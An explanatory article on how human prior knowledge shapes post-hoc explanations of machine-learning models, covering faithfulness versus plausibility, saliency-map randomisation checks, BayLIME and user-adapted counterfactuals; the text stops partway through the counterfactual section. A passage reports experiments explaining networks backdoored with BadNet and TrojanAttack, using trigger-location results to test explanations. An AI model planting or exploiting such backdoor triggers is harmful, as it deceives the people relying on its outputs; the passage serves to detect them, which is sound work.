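# Human prior knowledge in explanations of AI models: how it biases them and how to detect it

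## What it means to put prior knowledge into an explanation

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to show people why a trained model produces its outputs. Such a model might approve or reject a loan application, or label a photograph "horse". Many of these models are neural networks, which pass an input through layers of simple units. The numbers that a layer or unit computes for a given input are its activations. Anyone who has the network can read every activation, but there can be millions of them, and none is labelled with a meaning. Researchers therefore build explanation methods, which are procedures that turn a model's behaviour or activations into something a person can understand, such as a heat map over an image or a ranking of an applicant's details. The model to be explained is called the target model, and an explanation computed after that model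 has been trained is called a post-hoc explanation.

Most of these methods use prior knowledge, or a prior for short, which is anything an explanation method assumes before it examines the target model. An expert may tell the method which features should matter, or give it a diagram of what causes what. If a language model writes up the result, the write-up also reflects background knowledge from that model's own training. Priming a method means using human knowledge to adjust its inputs, settings, vocabulary or assumptions before it runs. Priors make explanations more readable and more stable, but they can also supply the content, so that readers mistake what people expected of the model for a finding.

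### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms for this worry, plausibility and faithfulness, come from research on language processing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates these two properties, which earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either one without the other. For example, a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people will probably produce plausible explanations of a model's output, but nothing guarantees that they match what the model did. The paper also describes a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of how the model reached it. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the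 worst case, because the judge will act on it.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against judging faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also advise against using gold labels (answers that people marked as correct beforehand), because these reflect human priors about what the model should do, and an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes too. Better user performance with explanations is also weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a heat map that marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and do better at their task, even though the specific words were highlighted by chance.

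Plausibility still has some value. *XALIGN* (2026), a study of visual tools for reading explanations, treats faithfulness and stability as necessary but argues that they don't guarantee an explanation people can act on. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes two kinds of failure: rationales that fit the model but that no one can use, and friendly stories only weakly tied to what the model did. But *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue because an explanation can persuade people whether or not it is faithful.

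### Why methods take in priors

A model seldom has only one correct explanation. For example, a bank's model might score loan applicants by taking their income in thousands of euros, subtracting half the loan in the same units, and adding 5 if they live in a favoured postcode. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 30. An applicant who earns €40,000, asks for €30,000 and lives outside the favoured postcodes scores 25 and is rejected. The bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €5,000 more, asked for €10,000 less, or lived in a favoured postcode. These explanations are called counterfactuals because each describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. All three are correct, and the model doesn't determine which one the bank should give the applicant.

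A correct counterfactual can also be useless. Under this formula, someone in the same postcode who earns 20 would have to borrow minus 20 to be approved. The Lamarr Institute's *Improving explainable Machine Learning through additional knowledge* uses almost the same example, a suggested loan amount below zero, to show why a counterfactual method needs outside knowledge about loans. Explanations that translate a model into human concepts can also have too many answers. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) points out that when the data and model allow several indistinguishable assignments of concepts, some further mechanism has to select one.

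Raw explanations are also often unreadable. The survey *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of activation maximisation, in which a researcher freezes a network and adjusts an image to find the ideal input for a class. Without a prior, the result tends to be an unrecognisable, fine-grained mosaic, so researchers add terms that favour smoother images.

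A marked patch on a photograph of skin may be enough for a doctor, but a patient needs background knowledge that the patch doesn't provide. Beckh and colleagues argue that purely data-driven explanations leave users to draw all the conclusions themselves, so in effect only experts can use them.

### Fit to the model and fit to the prior

Many uses of a prior come down to one calculation, or can at least be thought of that way. Write *f* for the target model and *e* for a candidate explanation. The method looks for the *e* that minimises

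misfit(*e*, *f*) + λ × misfit(*e*, prior)

The first term grows as the explanation gets the model wrong, and the second grows as it departs from what people assumed. The number λ (lambda), which is zero or more, sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. When λ is zero, the prior has no effect. When λ is very large, even a small departure from the prior outweighs almost any error about the model.

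The first term is the weak point because researchers have no agreed way to compute it. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the attempts they surveyed. Some researchers assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way, so they test whether an explanation can reproduce the model's decisions. Others assume that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, so they count it against a method if its explanations vary widely between near-identical cases. Researchers who work on heat maps tend to assume that parts of the input contribute independently, which lets them test a heat map by erasing the parts with the highest scores and checking that the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg don't necessarily endorse the last assumption, and it is hard to see why it would hold in general for a deep network.

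*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to make this precise with two conditions. The first, agreement, requires that an explanation's scores predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of intervening on the model, for example by masking a word. The second, validity, requires that the interventions produce only the kinds of altered states that the model's training covered. A model that wasn't trained on half-erased sentences might react to them in ways that have little to do with how it handles whole ones.

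Even so, measures of faithfulness are still only proxies for faithfulness itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about evaluating faithfulness, calls validating these measures an open problem, since they rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had expected something like this. They argue that an explanation approximates the model and so loses information, which makes it inaccurate for some inputs. They ask for degrees of faithfulness, by task or by region of the input space, rather than a yes-or-no verdict.

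### Choosing and overriding

All three counterfactuals for the rejected applicant fit the model perfectly, so the first term is zero for each. Suppose the bank rates how hard each change is for an applicant, giving 1 to borrowing less, 2 to earning more and 3 to moving house. The totals are then λ, 2λ and 3λ, so "borrow 10 less" has the lowest total for any λ above zero. The letter would still be true if the bank set λ to a million, because the prior here only chooses among explanations that fit the model equally well.

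Now suppose the question is how many points the same model adds for a favoured postcode. The answer is 5, but a credit officer feels sure that the bank doesn't lend by address and enters 0 as the prior. With squared errors, the method finds the number *p* that minimises (*p* − 5)² + λ*p*². Setting the derivative to zero gives *p* = 5/(1 + λ). The postcode appears to be worth 2.5 points when λ is 1 and 1 point when λ is 4, though the model still adds 5. Here the prior overrides what the model does, and the explanation is false by an amount that depends on λ, the weight given to the officer's opinion.

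Whether a prior overrides or chooses matters much more than whether a method has a prior at all. Overriding makes an explanation false, while choosing doesn't but can still do harm by omission. Suppose the bank tells its method to treat the applicant's address as fixed, which is reasonable because hardly anyone moves house to get a loan. Each letter will then be accurate, but none will mention postcodes, and a regulator could read ten thousand of them without learning that the model scores people by where they live.

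People who use prior knowledge to choose between seemingly equal explanations may actually be choosing a worse one, because the explanations may seem equal only because of how the fit was measured. Suppose that in the bank's records everyone from a favoured postcode earns more than 60 and nobody else does. Then "plus 5 for the postcode" and "plus 5 for earning over 60" reproduce every past score equally well, and someone who expects banks to care about income will pick the second. But if only the postcode changes on a new application, the second explanation predicts the wrong score. The credibility of a claim that two explanations are equally good therefore depends on how thoroughly their fit has been tested.

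As λ rises, the prior can go from choosing among explanations that fit the model to overriding the fit. If the prior penalises every explanation that fits, a large enough λ will favour one that doesn't. Where a method has an explicit λ, a fairly direct check is to compare the misfit to the model, excluding the prior penalty, for the explanations found with and without the prior. If the misfit is higher with the prior, the prior has overridden the fit to some degree.

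### Where the knowledge enters

Beckh and colleagues group the literature by three ways of using prior knowledge. Researchers can put it into the learning pipeline, through the training data, the model's design, the training objective or a check on the final output. They can put it into the explanation method. Or they can derive knowledge from explanations and feed it back into the pipeline, for example after an explanation shows that a classifier has been recognising horses by a photographer's watermark. Training a model to match human rationales, for instance by penalising a skin-cancer classifier when coloured patches beside a lesion influence its output, changes the model itself, so it differs from putting prior knowledge into an explanation of the model.

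A prior can enter an explanation method in roughly five places, a finer division than the survey's own. The first is the inputs. Many methods alter a feature and watch the output to find out what that feature contributes, and somebody has to decide which alterations are realistic. Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features by a rule from game theory, can use a causal graph (a diagram of which features affect which) for this. The second is the objective, where the λ formula applies almost literally. BayLIME, which scores the importance of features, combines an expert's estimate of each score with what it observes of the model. Beckh and colleagues also describe work by Mahajan and colleagues that penalizes infeasible values when searching for counterfactuals.

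The other ways of putting prior knowledge into an explanation have no explicit λ to control its strength. If people draw up a list of concepts and a method reports how strongly a network responds to each, the explanation can't include concepts outside the list, as if they carried an infinite penalty. The prior can also be a whole hypothesis, as when researchers propose an algorithm and test whether the network's activations match it. When a language model labels part of a network or describes another model's activations in prose, the prior comes from the language model. Nobody can set that prior to zero, because the same training gives the model both its ability to write and its expectations about what the description should contain.

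The survey is mostly optimistic about using prior knowledge to give explanations the context they lack, but its evidence doesn't fully support that optimism. Beckh and colleagues call evaluation the field's biggest challenge. Among the papers they reviewed that built knowledge into the learning pipeline, many never measured the quality of the explanations, and those that did used no common measure. They also warn that post-hoc explanations are approximations whose faithfulness nobody can ensure, and that adding a comprehensible source of knowledge "does not change that". Familiar vocabulary may even make the problem worse if it gives an unfaithful explanation more credibility.

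Kenza Amara's workshop paper *Processing, Priming, Probing* (2025) describes three kinds of human intervention, apparently in the order of its title: modifying the final explanation, adjusting priors within a fixed pipeline, and designing or refining explanations in new ways under human supervision. Amara warns that putting human-centredness first often makes explanations less accurate about the model's reasoning, behaviour and internal functioning. The abstract gives no figures for this loss of accuracy, but the postcode example shows one way it can happen. Amara's goal is "explainability alignment", meaning explanations that serve both the model and the human without sacrificing either. That seems achievable when several explanations fit the model equally well and people can pick the one they find clearest. It's harder to see how it works when the model does something people would find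 strange, since the explanation that suits them is then not the one that fits the model.

### Separating the prior from the model

Researchers can't tell how much of an explanation came from prior knowledge just by looking at it. Comparing it with a correct answer usually doesn't work either, because, as Beckh and colleagues note, producing a correct answer would require the knowledge of the model that explanation methods are meant to uncover. Researchers have to run an experiment instead, and most useful experiments follow one of four designs.

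- In a randomised-model control, the researcher runs the same explanation method on a network with random weights, to see what it produces when the network has learned nothing.
- In a randomised-prior control, the researcher replaces the human knowledge with a random or reversed version while the target model stays fixed.
- In a no-access baseline, a person or program produces the explanation, or answers the evaluation questions, without access to the target model's internals.
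- With planted ground truth, the experimenter builds or trains the target model so as to know in advance what a correct explanation must contain.

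## Saliency maps that hardly change when the network is randomised

The randomised-model control is best known for its use on saliency maps, which are heat maps marking the pixels that most affect a model's output. Researchers compare the trained network's map of a photograph with the map from a copy whose weights (the numbers adjusted during training) are random. If the two maps look alike, no one can tell from the map alone whether the network has learned anything. The control also applies to written labels for parts of a language model and to tests of a proposed algorithm.

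### From the class score back to the pixels

An image classifier computes a score for each class. The plain gradient map shows how fast one of those scores would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. To compute it, a program starts at the score and works back to the image, layer by layer. Many layers end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit that the ReLU has set to zero has no effect on the score, so the program passes nothing back through it.

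Gradient maps usually look like noise. Guided Backpropagation produces much cleaner maps by also setting negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Suppose brightening a pixel by 1 raises two active ReLUs by 1 each, and the first increase raises the class score by 2 while the second lowers it by 3. The gradient is 2 − 3 = −1, so a brighter pixel lowers the score. Guided Backpropagation drops the −3 and gives +2, which has the wrong sign.

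*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) attributes the crisp look to this extra step, which it calls the backward ReLU, together with the small filters of convolutional networks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) grants that the maps are more appealing but sees no clear sense in which they are better. The backward ReLU is in effect a prior about what an explanation should look like, and it has no λ that could be lowered to weaken it.

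Grad-CAM uses the grids of activations in the last convolutional layer, each of which records where in the image one learned pattern appears. Write *A*ₖ for the *k*-th grid and αₖ for the gradient of the class score averaged over that grid. The map is then

ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ)

so a grid counts for more if the score depends on it more. These grids are much coarser than the image, and the map is a blurry patch when stretched to full size. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the patch by the Guided Backpropagation map to get fine detail back.

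### The 2018 experiments

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran the control on an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet photographs and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They started by randomising the layer nearest the output, then added one layer at a time until no learned weights were left, which took 17 steps for Inception. After each step they compared the new map with the original. In a second version they randomised a single layer at a time, keeping the trained weights in the others.

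They used four measures of similarity. Two were rank correlations, which compare how two maps order the pixels by score. One of these took the signs of the scores into account and the other ignored them. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. To calibrate the measures, the researchers compared real saliency maps with random noise. All four gave values within 0.005 of zero, so a high value indicates a real resemblance.

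Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change in any of the networks, however much of the network was random. The researchers also tried Guided Backpropagation on a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, and its maps were virtually indistinguishable from those of a completely random network.

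Two other methods gave mixed results. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and Integrated Gradients does something similar with gradients collected over scaled versions of the image. A bird was still visible in both kinds of map after several blocks of the network had been randomised. The rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, but fell to zero almost at once when they were included. To find the cause, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients. The structure of the image dominated the product, especially for digits on a blank background. So the visible bird came from the photograph, and the network mostly determined whether each pixel counted for or against the class.

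In their other test, they shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing images, then trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. Its gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels. Guided Backpropagation maps changed too, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations of a working classifier.

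An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the saliency maps and found that Guided Backpropagation and its variants resembled it most. They suggest that the convolutional design is partly responsible. In a network with a single 3×3 filter followed by a ReLU and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which neighbouring ReLUs are active. Within a uniform region, the same neighbouring ReLUs are active for every pixel, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge the pattern differs, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random. People who see a sharply outlined bird may well take the outline as evidence that the classifier recognised the bird, and Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias here.

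### Why random filters can redraw an image

Nie and colleagues proved that Guided Backpropagation approximately recovers the input image in a simple random network. The network applies one layer of random filters to every small patch of the image, and a ReLU passes on only the positive responses. Treated as vectors, a filter and a patch give a positive response when they point at least slightly in the same direction. The filters that respond positively to a given patch are otherwise random, so their average points towards the patch.

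The backward ReLU keeps only the filters that raise the class score. With enough filters, their sum across all patches is approximately a copy of the image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain. For 3×3 filters on a colour image, an estimated number on the order of a thousand is enough to keep the error below 0.1. A plain gradient also includes the filters that lower the score, and the two groups cancel, leaving random noise.

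They extend the argument to deeper random networks, and they observed similar behaviour in a trained VGG-16 (a convolutional classifier). For a photograph of a tabby cat, its Guided Backpropagation maps were almost the same for every class they tried, while its gradient map changed greatly. But the theorem covers only random weights. Training can push the filters into a narrow range of directions, so that some image patches activate none of them and drop out of the map. Which patches are missing from a trained network's Guided Backpropagation map may therefore still depend on what the network learned.

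### What the control proves

If a method gives the same map for an image whatever the network's weights are, the map can't depend on anything the network learned. But a map that changes with the weights isn't necessarily faithful. A program that ignored the network and output new random noise each time would also pass a randomisation check, because its maps would always differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore calls these checks necessary but not sufficient.

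Yona and Greenfeld argue that even when a method fails the randomisation test, the task may be the cause. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network would highlight the digit, and a map for a random network might reasonably highlight it too. They therefore built tasks in which only part of the image determines the label. In one, each image put two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted both photographs for the untrained network and the espresso for the trained one. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the task was to notice that the bottom half of a digit was missing.

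Their evidence consists of example maps on constructed tasks, but that is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model. It doesn't show that the method is reliable for ordinary photographs with one central object, where the 2018 failures occurred. Anyone relying on such a map should probably run the control on their own task first.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between the randomisation test and a second test, which blurs parts of an image and checks whether the network's output changes most when the blurred parts are those with the highest scores in the map. Guided Backpropagation did clearly better on the blurring test than the gradient methods that beat it under randomisation. So did several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the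 class score back through the network in proportion to what each unit contributed.

They blame the similarity measure for part of the conflict. SSIM between maps *A* and *B* contains the factor

(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a constant. If either map is pure noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is small. A noisy method therefore gets a good score whether or not the noise has anything to do with the network, and gradient maps are noisy.

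The other part of their explanation covers randomising from the top. Split the network into lower layers φ and upper layers *g*, so that its output is *g*(φ(*x*)). If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel whatever *g* is, so a faithful map has to leave it blank both before and after *g* is randomised. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of a trained VGG-16 and randomised the rest. The LRP maps still highlighted faces and the outline of a fish, and still marked grass and the surface of a lake as unimportant. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports a similar sequence for its own method, whose maps lose object structure before edges because the layers that detect edges are randomised last.

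These are good reasons not to rank methods by their randomisation scores, the practice Binder and colleagues mainly object to. They are weaker reasons to discount Guided Backpropagation's failure. Noise helps a method pass, so it can't explain a failure, and after the last step of the 2018 procedure the network had no trained layers left for a map to reflect. The good results under blurring are also weaker evidence than they seem, since a classifier may depend on the object's outlines, in which case a map that merely traces outlines would also do well.

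In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström and colleagues later tried to fix the test. Many researchers still run a version close to the original, sometimes with a caveat. For instance, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticisms of top-down randomisation and uses the test only as a complementary check.

### Results for current methods

Recent results are mixed and depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) concludes that cosine similarity alone is unreliable for smooth maps, after testing a vision transformer with a built-in explanation map. After full randomisation, the map's cosine similarity to the original was still 0.963, which suggests failure, but the overlap between the top tenth of patches in the two maps fell to 0.109, about what chance would give, and the rank correlation became negative.

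*FedXCrop* (2026) ran the layer-by-layer test on a model that classifies crop diseases, using 40 images. Grad-CAM's correlation with the original map fell to 0.39 as soon as the final classifier was random. The correlation for SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, was 0.75 and then 0.81, and fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier layers were random too. The paper calls this a partial failure and attributes it to low-level image structure. Under Binder's argument about intact lower layers, the high early values would count less against SmoothGrad.

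*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) makes the broadest recent comparison, leaving out SSIM because of Binder's criticism. It randomised every convolutional and linear layer but kept the trained values of the normalisation layers and a few parts of the transformer, and it averaged the results over 565 photographs. It didn't test Guided Backpropagation. In the table, values near zero mean that the map changed with the weights. LIME and KernelSHAP score regions of an image by altering them and measuring how the output changes.

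| Method | VGG-16, rank correlation | VGG-16, edge similarity | Vision transformer, rank correlation | Vision transformer, edge similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 | not tested | not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.272 | 0.362 |
| LRP-ε | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.165 | 0.300 |
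| LIME | 0.257 | 0.864 | 0.248 | 0.861 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | 0.868 | 0.131 | 0.867 |

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM still pass the randomisation test, as they did in 2018. The paper's own method, which treats the backward calculation as a game between two players, had the highest rank correlation between maps from the trained and randomised transformer, at 0.454. Yet the routes that the calculation takes through the trained and randomised networks differed about as much as the routes through two unrelated random networks. So a calculation can depend heavily on the weights even when the map it produces does not. The paper acknowledges that such a map is still inadequate for debugging a model.

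LIME and KernelSHAP have the highest edge similarity in the table because both divide the photograph into superpixels before they use the network, then give each superpixel a single score. Superpixels are patches of similar colour whose borders tend to follow the edges in the image. The low rank correlations, especially for KernelSHAP, show that the scores do change with the weights. But the outlines come from the photograph, so a crisp dog shape in such a map is no evidence that the network detected a dog.

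## Expert knowledge as a term in the calculation: BayLIME and user-adapted counterfactuals

LIME divides a photograph into regions based on the image, then uses the network's outputs to score each region. BayLIME, an extension of LIME, combines that score with a prior estimate. The estimate has its own weight in the formula, so anyone who knows the weight can calculate how much of a reported score comes from the prior and how much from the model.

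### How LIME scores a feature

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It explains one prediction at a time by fitting a much simpler model, called a surrogate, to the target model's behaviour near a single input. The procedure has five steps.

1. Divide the input into *m* features, such as the superpixels of a photograph or the columns of a loan application.
2. Make *n* altered copies of the input. For a photograph, switch each superpixel on or off at random. For a table, draw random values for the numbers.
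3. Run the target model on every copy and record its output, for instance the probability of "Bernese mountain dog".
4. Give each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original. A formula called the kernel sets these weights, and the kernel's width determines how far away a copy can be and still count.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, with one coefficient per feature.

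Each coefficient estimates how much the output changes, near this input, when its feature changes by one unit. LIME ranks the features by the absolute values of their coefficients.

The random copies make the result unstable. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) explained the same photograph of a Bernese mountain dog three times, using 100 copies each time, and got three noticeably different explanations. More copies would help, but LIME has to query the target model for each one, and these queries take up nearly all of its running time. On their laptop, a 20-second limit allowed only about 100 copies.

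The kernel width is a second problem, since changing it can reverse an explanation and there is no effective way to find the best value. According to Zhao and colleagues, the best available strategy is to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense, which they admit invites bias. So the expectations of whoever picks the width can influence plain LIME's explanations too.

### The prior in BayLIME

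BayLIME replaces the linear fit in step 5 with a Bayesian one. Before looking at any copies, it assumes that the coefficients follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ₀ and precision λ. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high λ expresses confidence that the coefficients are close to μ₀. It also assumes that the target model's outputs scatter around the linear fit with precision α. The reported coefficients are then the posterior mean, which is the average estimate after combining the prior with the copies:

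μₙ = (λ*I* + α*X*ᵀ*WX*)⁻¹ (λμ₀ + α*X*ᵀ*Wy*)

Here *X* has one row per altered copy, *y* lists the target model's outputs, *W* holds the kernel weights and *I* is the identity matrix. The formula is easier to read for a single numerical feature when every copy has the same weight *w*:

μₙ = [λ / (λ + α*wn*)] μ₀ + [α*wn* / (λ + α*wn*)] β̂

where β̂ is the slope estimated from the copies alone. This is a weighted average of the prior and the data, with weights proportional to their precisions, λ and α*wn*. Zhao and colleagues describe λ as a count of imaginary data points that the analyst had already seen before the experiment. The same answer comes from minimising squared error plus a penalty for departing from μ₀, so the general formula with λ applies here directly, except that what matters is the ratio λ/α.

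BayLIME has three settings. With "non-informative" priors, μ₀ is zero and the program estimates λ and α from the copies. With "partial" priors, the user supplies μ₀ and λ, and the program estimates α. With "full" priors, the user supplies all three.

Setting μ₀ to zero still assumes that features don't matter until the data show otherwise. Standard LIME makes the same assumption, because by default it fits its linear model by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Unlike a prior centred on 0.80, though, a prior centred on zero can only shrink a coefficient, not give it a direction.

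### A slope that comes mostly from the prior

Suppose a model's local slope for some feature is 0.10, so the feature barely matters. An expert expects it to matter a great deal and sets the prior mean to 0.80, with a prior precision of 200. If the copies provide a data precision of 100, and their estimate happens to be exactly right, BayLIME reports

(200 × 0.80 + 100 × 0.10) / 300 = 0.57

The expert's prior has two thirds of the weight, but a reader who sees 0.57 will conclude that the model relies heavily on the feature. Repeating the run won't reveal the problem, because the prior is the same every time.

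One way to expose it is a prior-weight sweep, which repeats the calculation with the same copies and different values of λ. Another is the randomised-prior control, which in its simplest form reverses the prior's sign. The table combines the two, keeping the data precision at 100.

| Prior precision λ | Reported slope, prior mean 0.80 | Reported slope, prior mean −0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
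| 20 | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| 50 | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| 200 | 0.57 | −0.50 |
| 800 | 0.72 | −0.70 |

The reported slope follows the prior. If the copies determined it, the numbers would stay close to 0.10 down both columns. At λ = 200, reversing the expert's opinion reverses the explanation. A reversed prior with a precision of only 12.5, an eighth of the data precision, brings the slope to zero.

The two results at λ = 200 also give the prior's share exactly. They differ by 1.07 and the two prior means differ by 1.60, so the prior's share is 1.07/1.60, or two thirds. The average of the two results, 0.033, is the data's contribution, and dividing it by the data's share of one third gives back the model's slope of 0.10. This works because the posterior mean is a linear function of μ₀ when everything else is fixed. Under the "partial" setting, however, the program re-estimates α for each prior. A prior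 that fits the copies badly makes the outputs look noisier, which lowers α and can give the bad prior even more weight. The control should therefore use the same copies and the same α for both priors.

Reversal can't detect the influence of a prior mean of 0, such as the one the credit officer entered for the effect of a postcode, because reversing 0 leaves it unchanged. Shuffling the prior means among the features catches this case, because the postcode then receives a number meant for another feature. Several random shuffles are better than one, since a single shuffle may give features numbers close to their original ones.

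The third test is to add samples. With a data precision of 10,000 instead of 100, the original prior gives a slope of 0.11 and the reversed prior gives 0.08, so the expert's opinion hardly matters. To bring a prior's share below 5%, the data precision has to be more than 19 times λ, or 3,800 in this example. That can take many more model queries, which people may well have adopted a prior to avoid. Someone who can't run that many for every explanation could still do so for a small subset.

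All three tests measure how much the prior contributed. They don't show whether β̂, the estimate without the prior, describes the model well. With unlimited copies, BayLIME converges on LIME's estimate for the same kernel, but that estimate is a straight-line fit, which may match a complicated model badly however many copies there are.

The randomised-model control from the saliency experiments is also useful here. If a random network's local slope is 0, the expert's prior with the original settings still gives a reported slope of 0.53, so the feature would seem important to a network that has learned nothing.

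### Zhao and colleagues' experiments

No human experts supplied priors for the published experiments. Zhao and colleagues took them instead from earlier LIME explanations of similar inputs, Grad-CAM maps of the same image, and NeuralCleanse, a program that looks for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that makes a network give a wrong answer whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. All three kinds of prior come from examining the target model, so they are early evidence that BayLIME combines with later evidence, rather than priors in the strict sense of knowledge held before anyone examined the model.

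The choice of λ was partly a matter of judgement. For priors from similar inputs, λ was the number of those inputs, and for NeuralCleanse it was the number of classes. For Grad-CAM, it was the number of activation grids in the last convolutional layer multiplied by the ratio of the grid's width to the image's, which treats each grid as roughly equivalent to one altered copy. For Inception v3 this gives 2048 × 8/299 = 54.8. This equivalence is only an analogy, so a sweep over λ would be worth running even for this careful choice.

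The BayLIME paper measures consistency by repeating each explanation 200 times and calculating Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings don't agree at all and 1 when they are identical. On Boston house-price data, LIME's consistency was very low with fewer than about 200 perturbed copies of the input. BayLIME with non-informative priors did no better, but informative priors improved consistency, and more so when λ/α was 200 than when it was 20. In one plot, consistency starts high because BayLIME repeats its prior when it has almost no copies, then falls and rises again as the number of copies grows. The paper attributes the dip to a tension between the prior, which is perfectly consistent because it never changes, and estimates from large samples, which are fairly consistent.

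The kernel experiment has the same limitation. Zhao and colleagues drew 5,000 random pairs of kernel widths and divided the distance between the two resulting explanations by the difference between the widths. Explanations with informative priors changed clearly less. But the prior doesn't depend on the kernel, so any prior with enough weight, even a reversed one, would produce this improvement, and neither experiment is evidence that the explanations are faithful.

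The BayLIME paper tested faithfulness separately, with a deletion test and an insertion test. The deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how fast the predicted probability falls. The insertion test adds them back and measures how fast it rises. The paper compared BayLIME with LIME, SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) and the Grad-CAM maps that had served as priors, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each sample size, from 50 to 500 perturbed copies of each photograph. BayLIME did best in what the paper considers the practical range, about 100 to 400 copies, and its lead over LIME shrank as the number of copies grew. These tests are much better evidence of faithfulness than consistency is, but they use only the order of the features. An explanation that inflated a slope from 0.10 to 0.57 would get the same score as long as the order didn't change.

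The backdoor experiment has a known ground truth, because the attacker knows where the trigger is. Zhao and colleagues explained 500 attacked images of traffic signs for each of two networks, one attacked with BadNet and the other with TrojanAttack. They measured how much the highlighted area overlapped the trigger (1 is a perfect match) and how far the highlighted parts were from it (0 is best).

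| Network and measure | NeuralCleanse (the prior) | LIME | BayLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, overlap | 0.000 | 0.385 | 0.406 |
| BadNet, distance | 0.121 | 0.212 | 0.178 |
| TrojanAttack, overlap | 0.150 | 0.599 | 0.637 |
| TrojanAttack, distance | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.049 |

BayLIME has the best overlap for both networks, but only by 0.02 and 0.04. On distance it falls between the prior and LIME, as expected of an average. The BadNet result is more interesting because the prior helped even though it missed the trigger completely. The prior was close to the trigger, and the researchers had spread the suspected trigger over nearby pixels before using it.

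That is also as close as the experiments come to testing a bad prior. Zhao and colleagues concede that, with a bad prior, BayLIME could give explanations that are "consistently and robustly bad". They call it cheating to choose a prior because its explanations look good to users. They argue that a prior is evidence, and that it would be unwise to discard evidence without a sound reason.

This defence is convincing for the priors they used. It is weaker for a doctor's opinion about which symptoms matter, because that opinion is evidence about the disease and only indirectly about the model. An accurate diagnostic model probably uses many of the symptoms that doctors use, so the opinion has some value. But people often want an explanation to find out whether the model relies on something it shouldn't, and in that case an expert's prior biases the answer towards "no".

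### Counterfactuals in the user's own terms

A strong prior can make a BayLIME explanation false. A counterfactual method can give users' knowledge any weight without this risk, provided it accepts only changes that alter the model's decision. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues, 2022) presents such a method, called KICE.

Their example is a patient whom a model classes as at risk of diabetes. The nearest counterfactual might tell the patient to lower their blood sugar by 0.5 g/L and eat 50 g more carbohydrate. A patient who thinks in terms of exercise and weight may get more from being told to run 30 minutes longer and lose 2 kg. KICE represents the user's knowledge as a list *E* of familiar features. For an input *x*, it looks for the altered input *e* that minimises

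‖*x* − *e*‖² + λ‖*x* − *e*‖²_outside *E*

among all inputs to which the model gives a different class. The first term is the squared distance between the original and the altered input. The second counts only the part of that distance that lies along features the user doesn't know.

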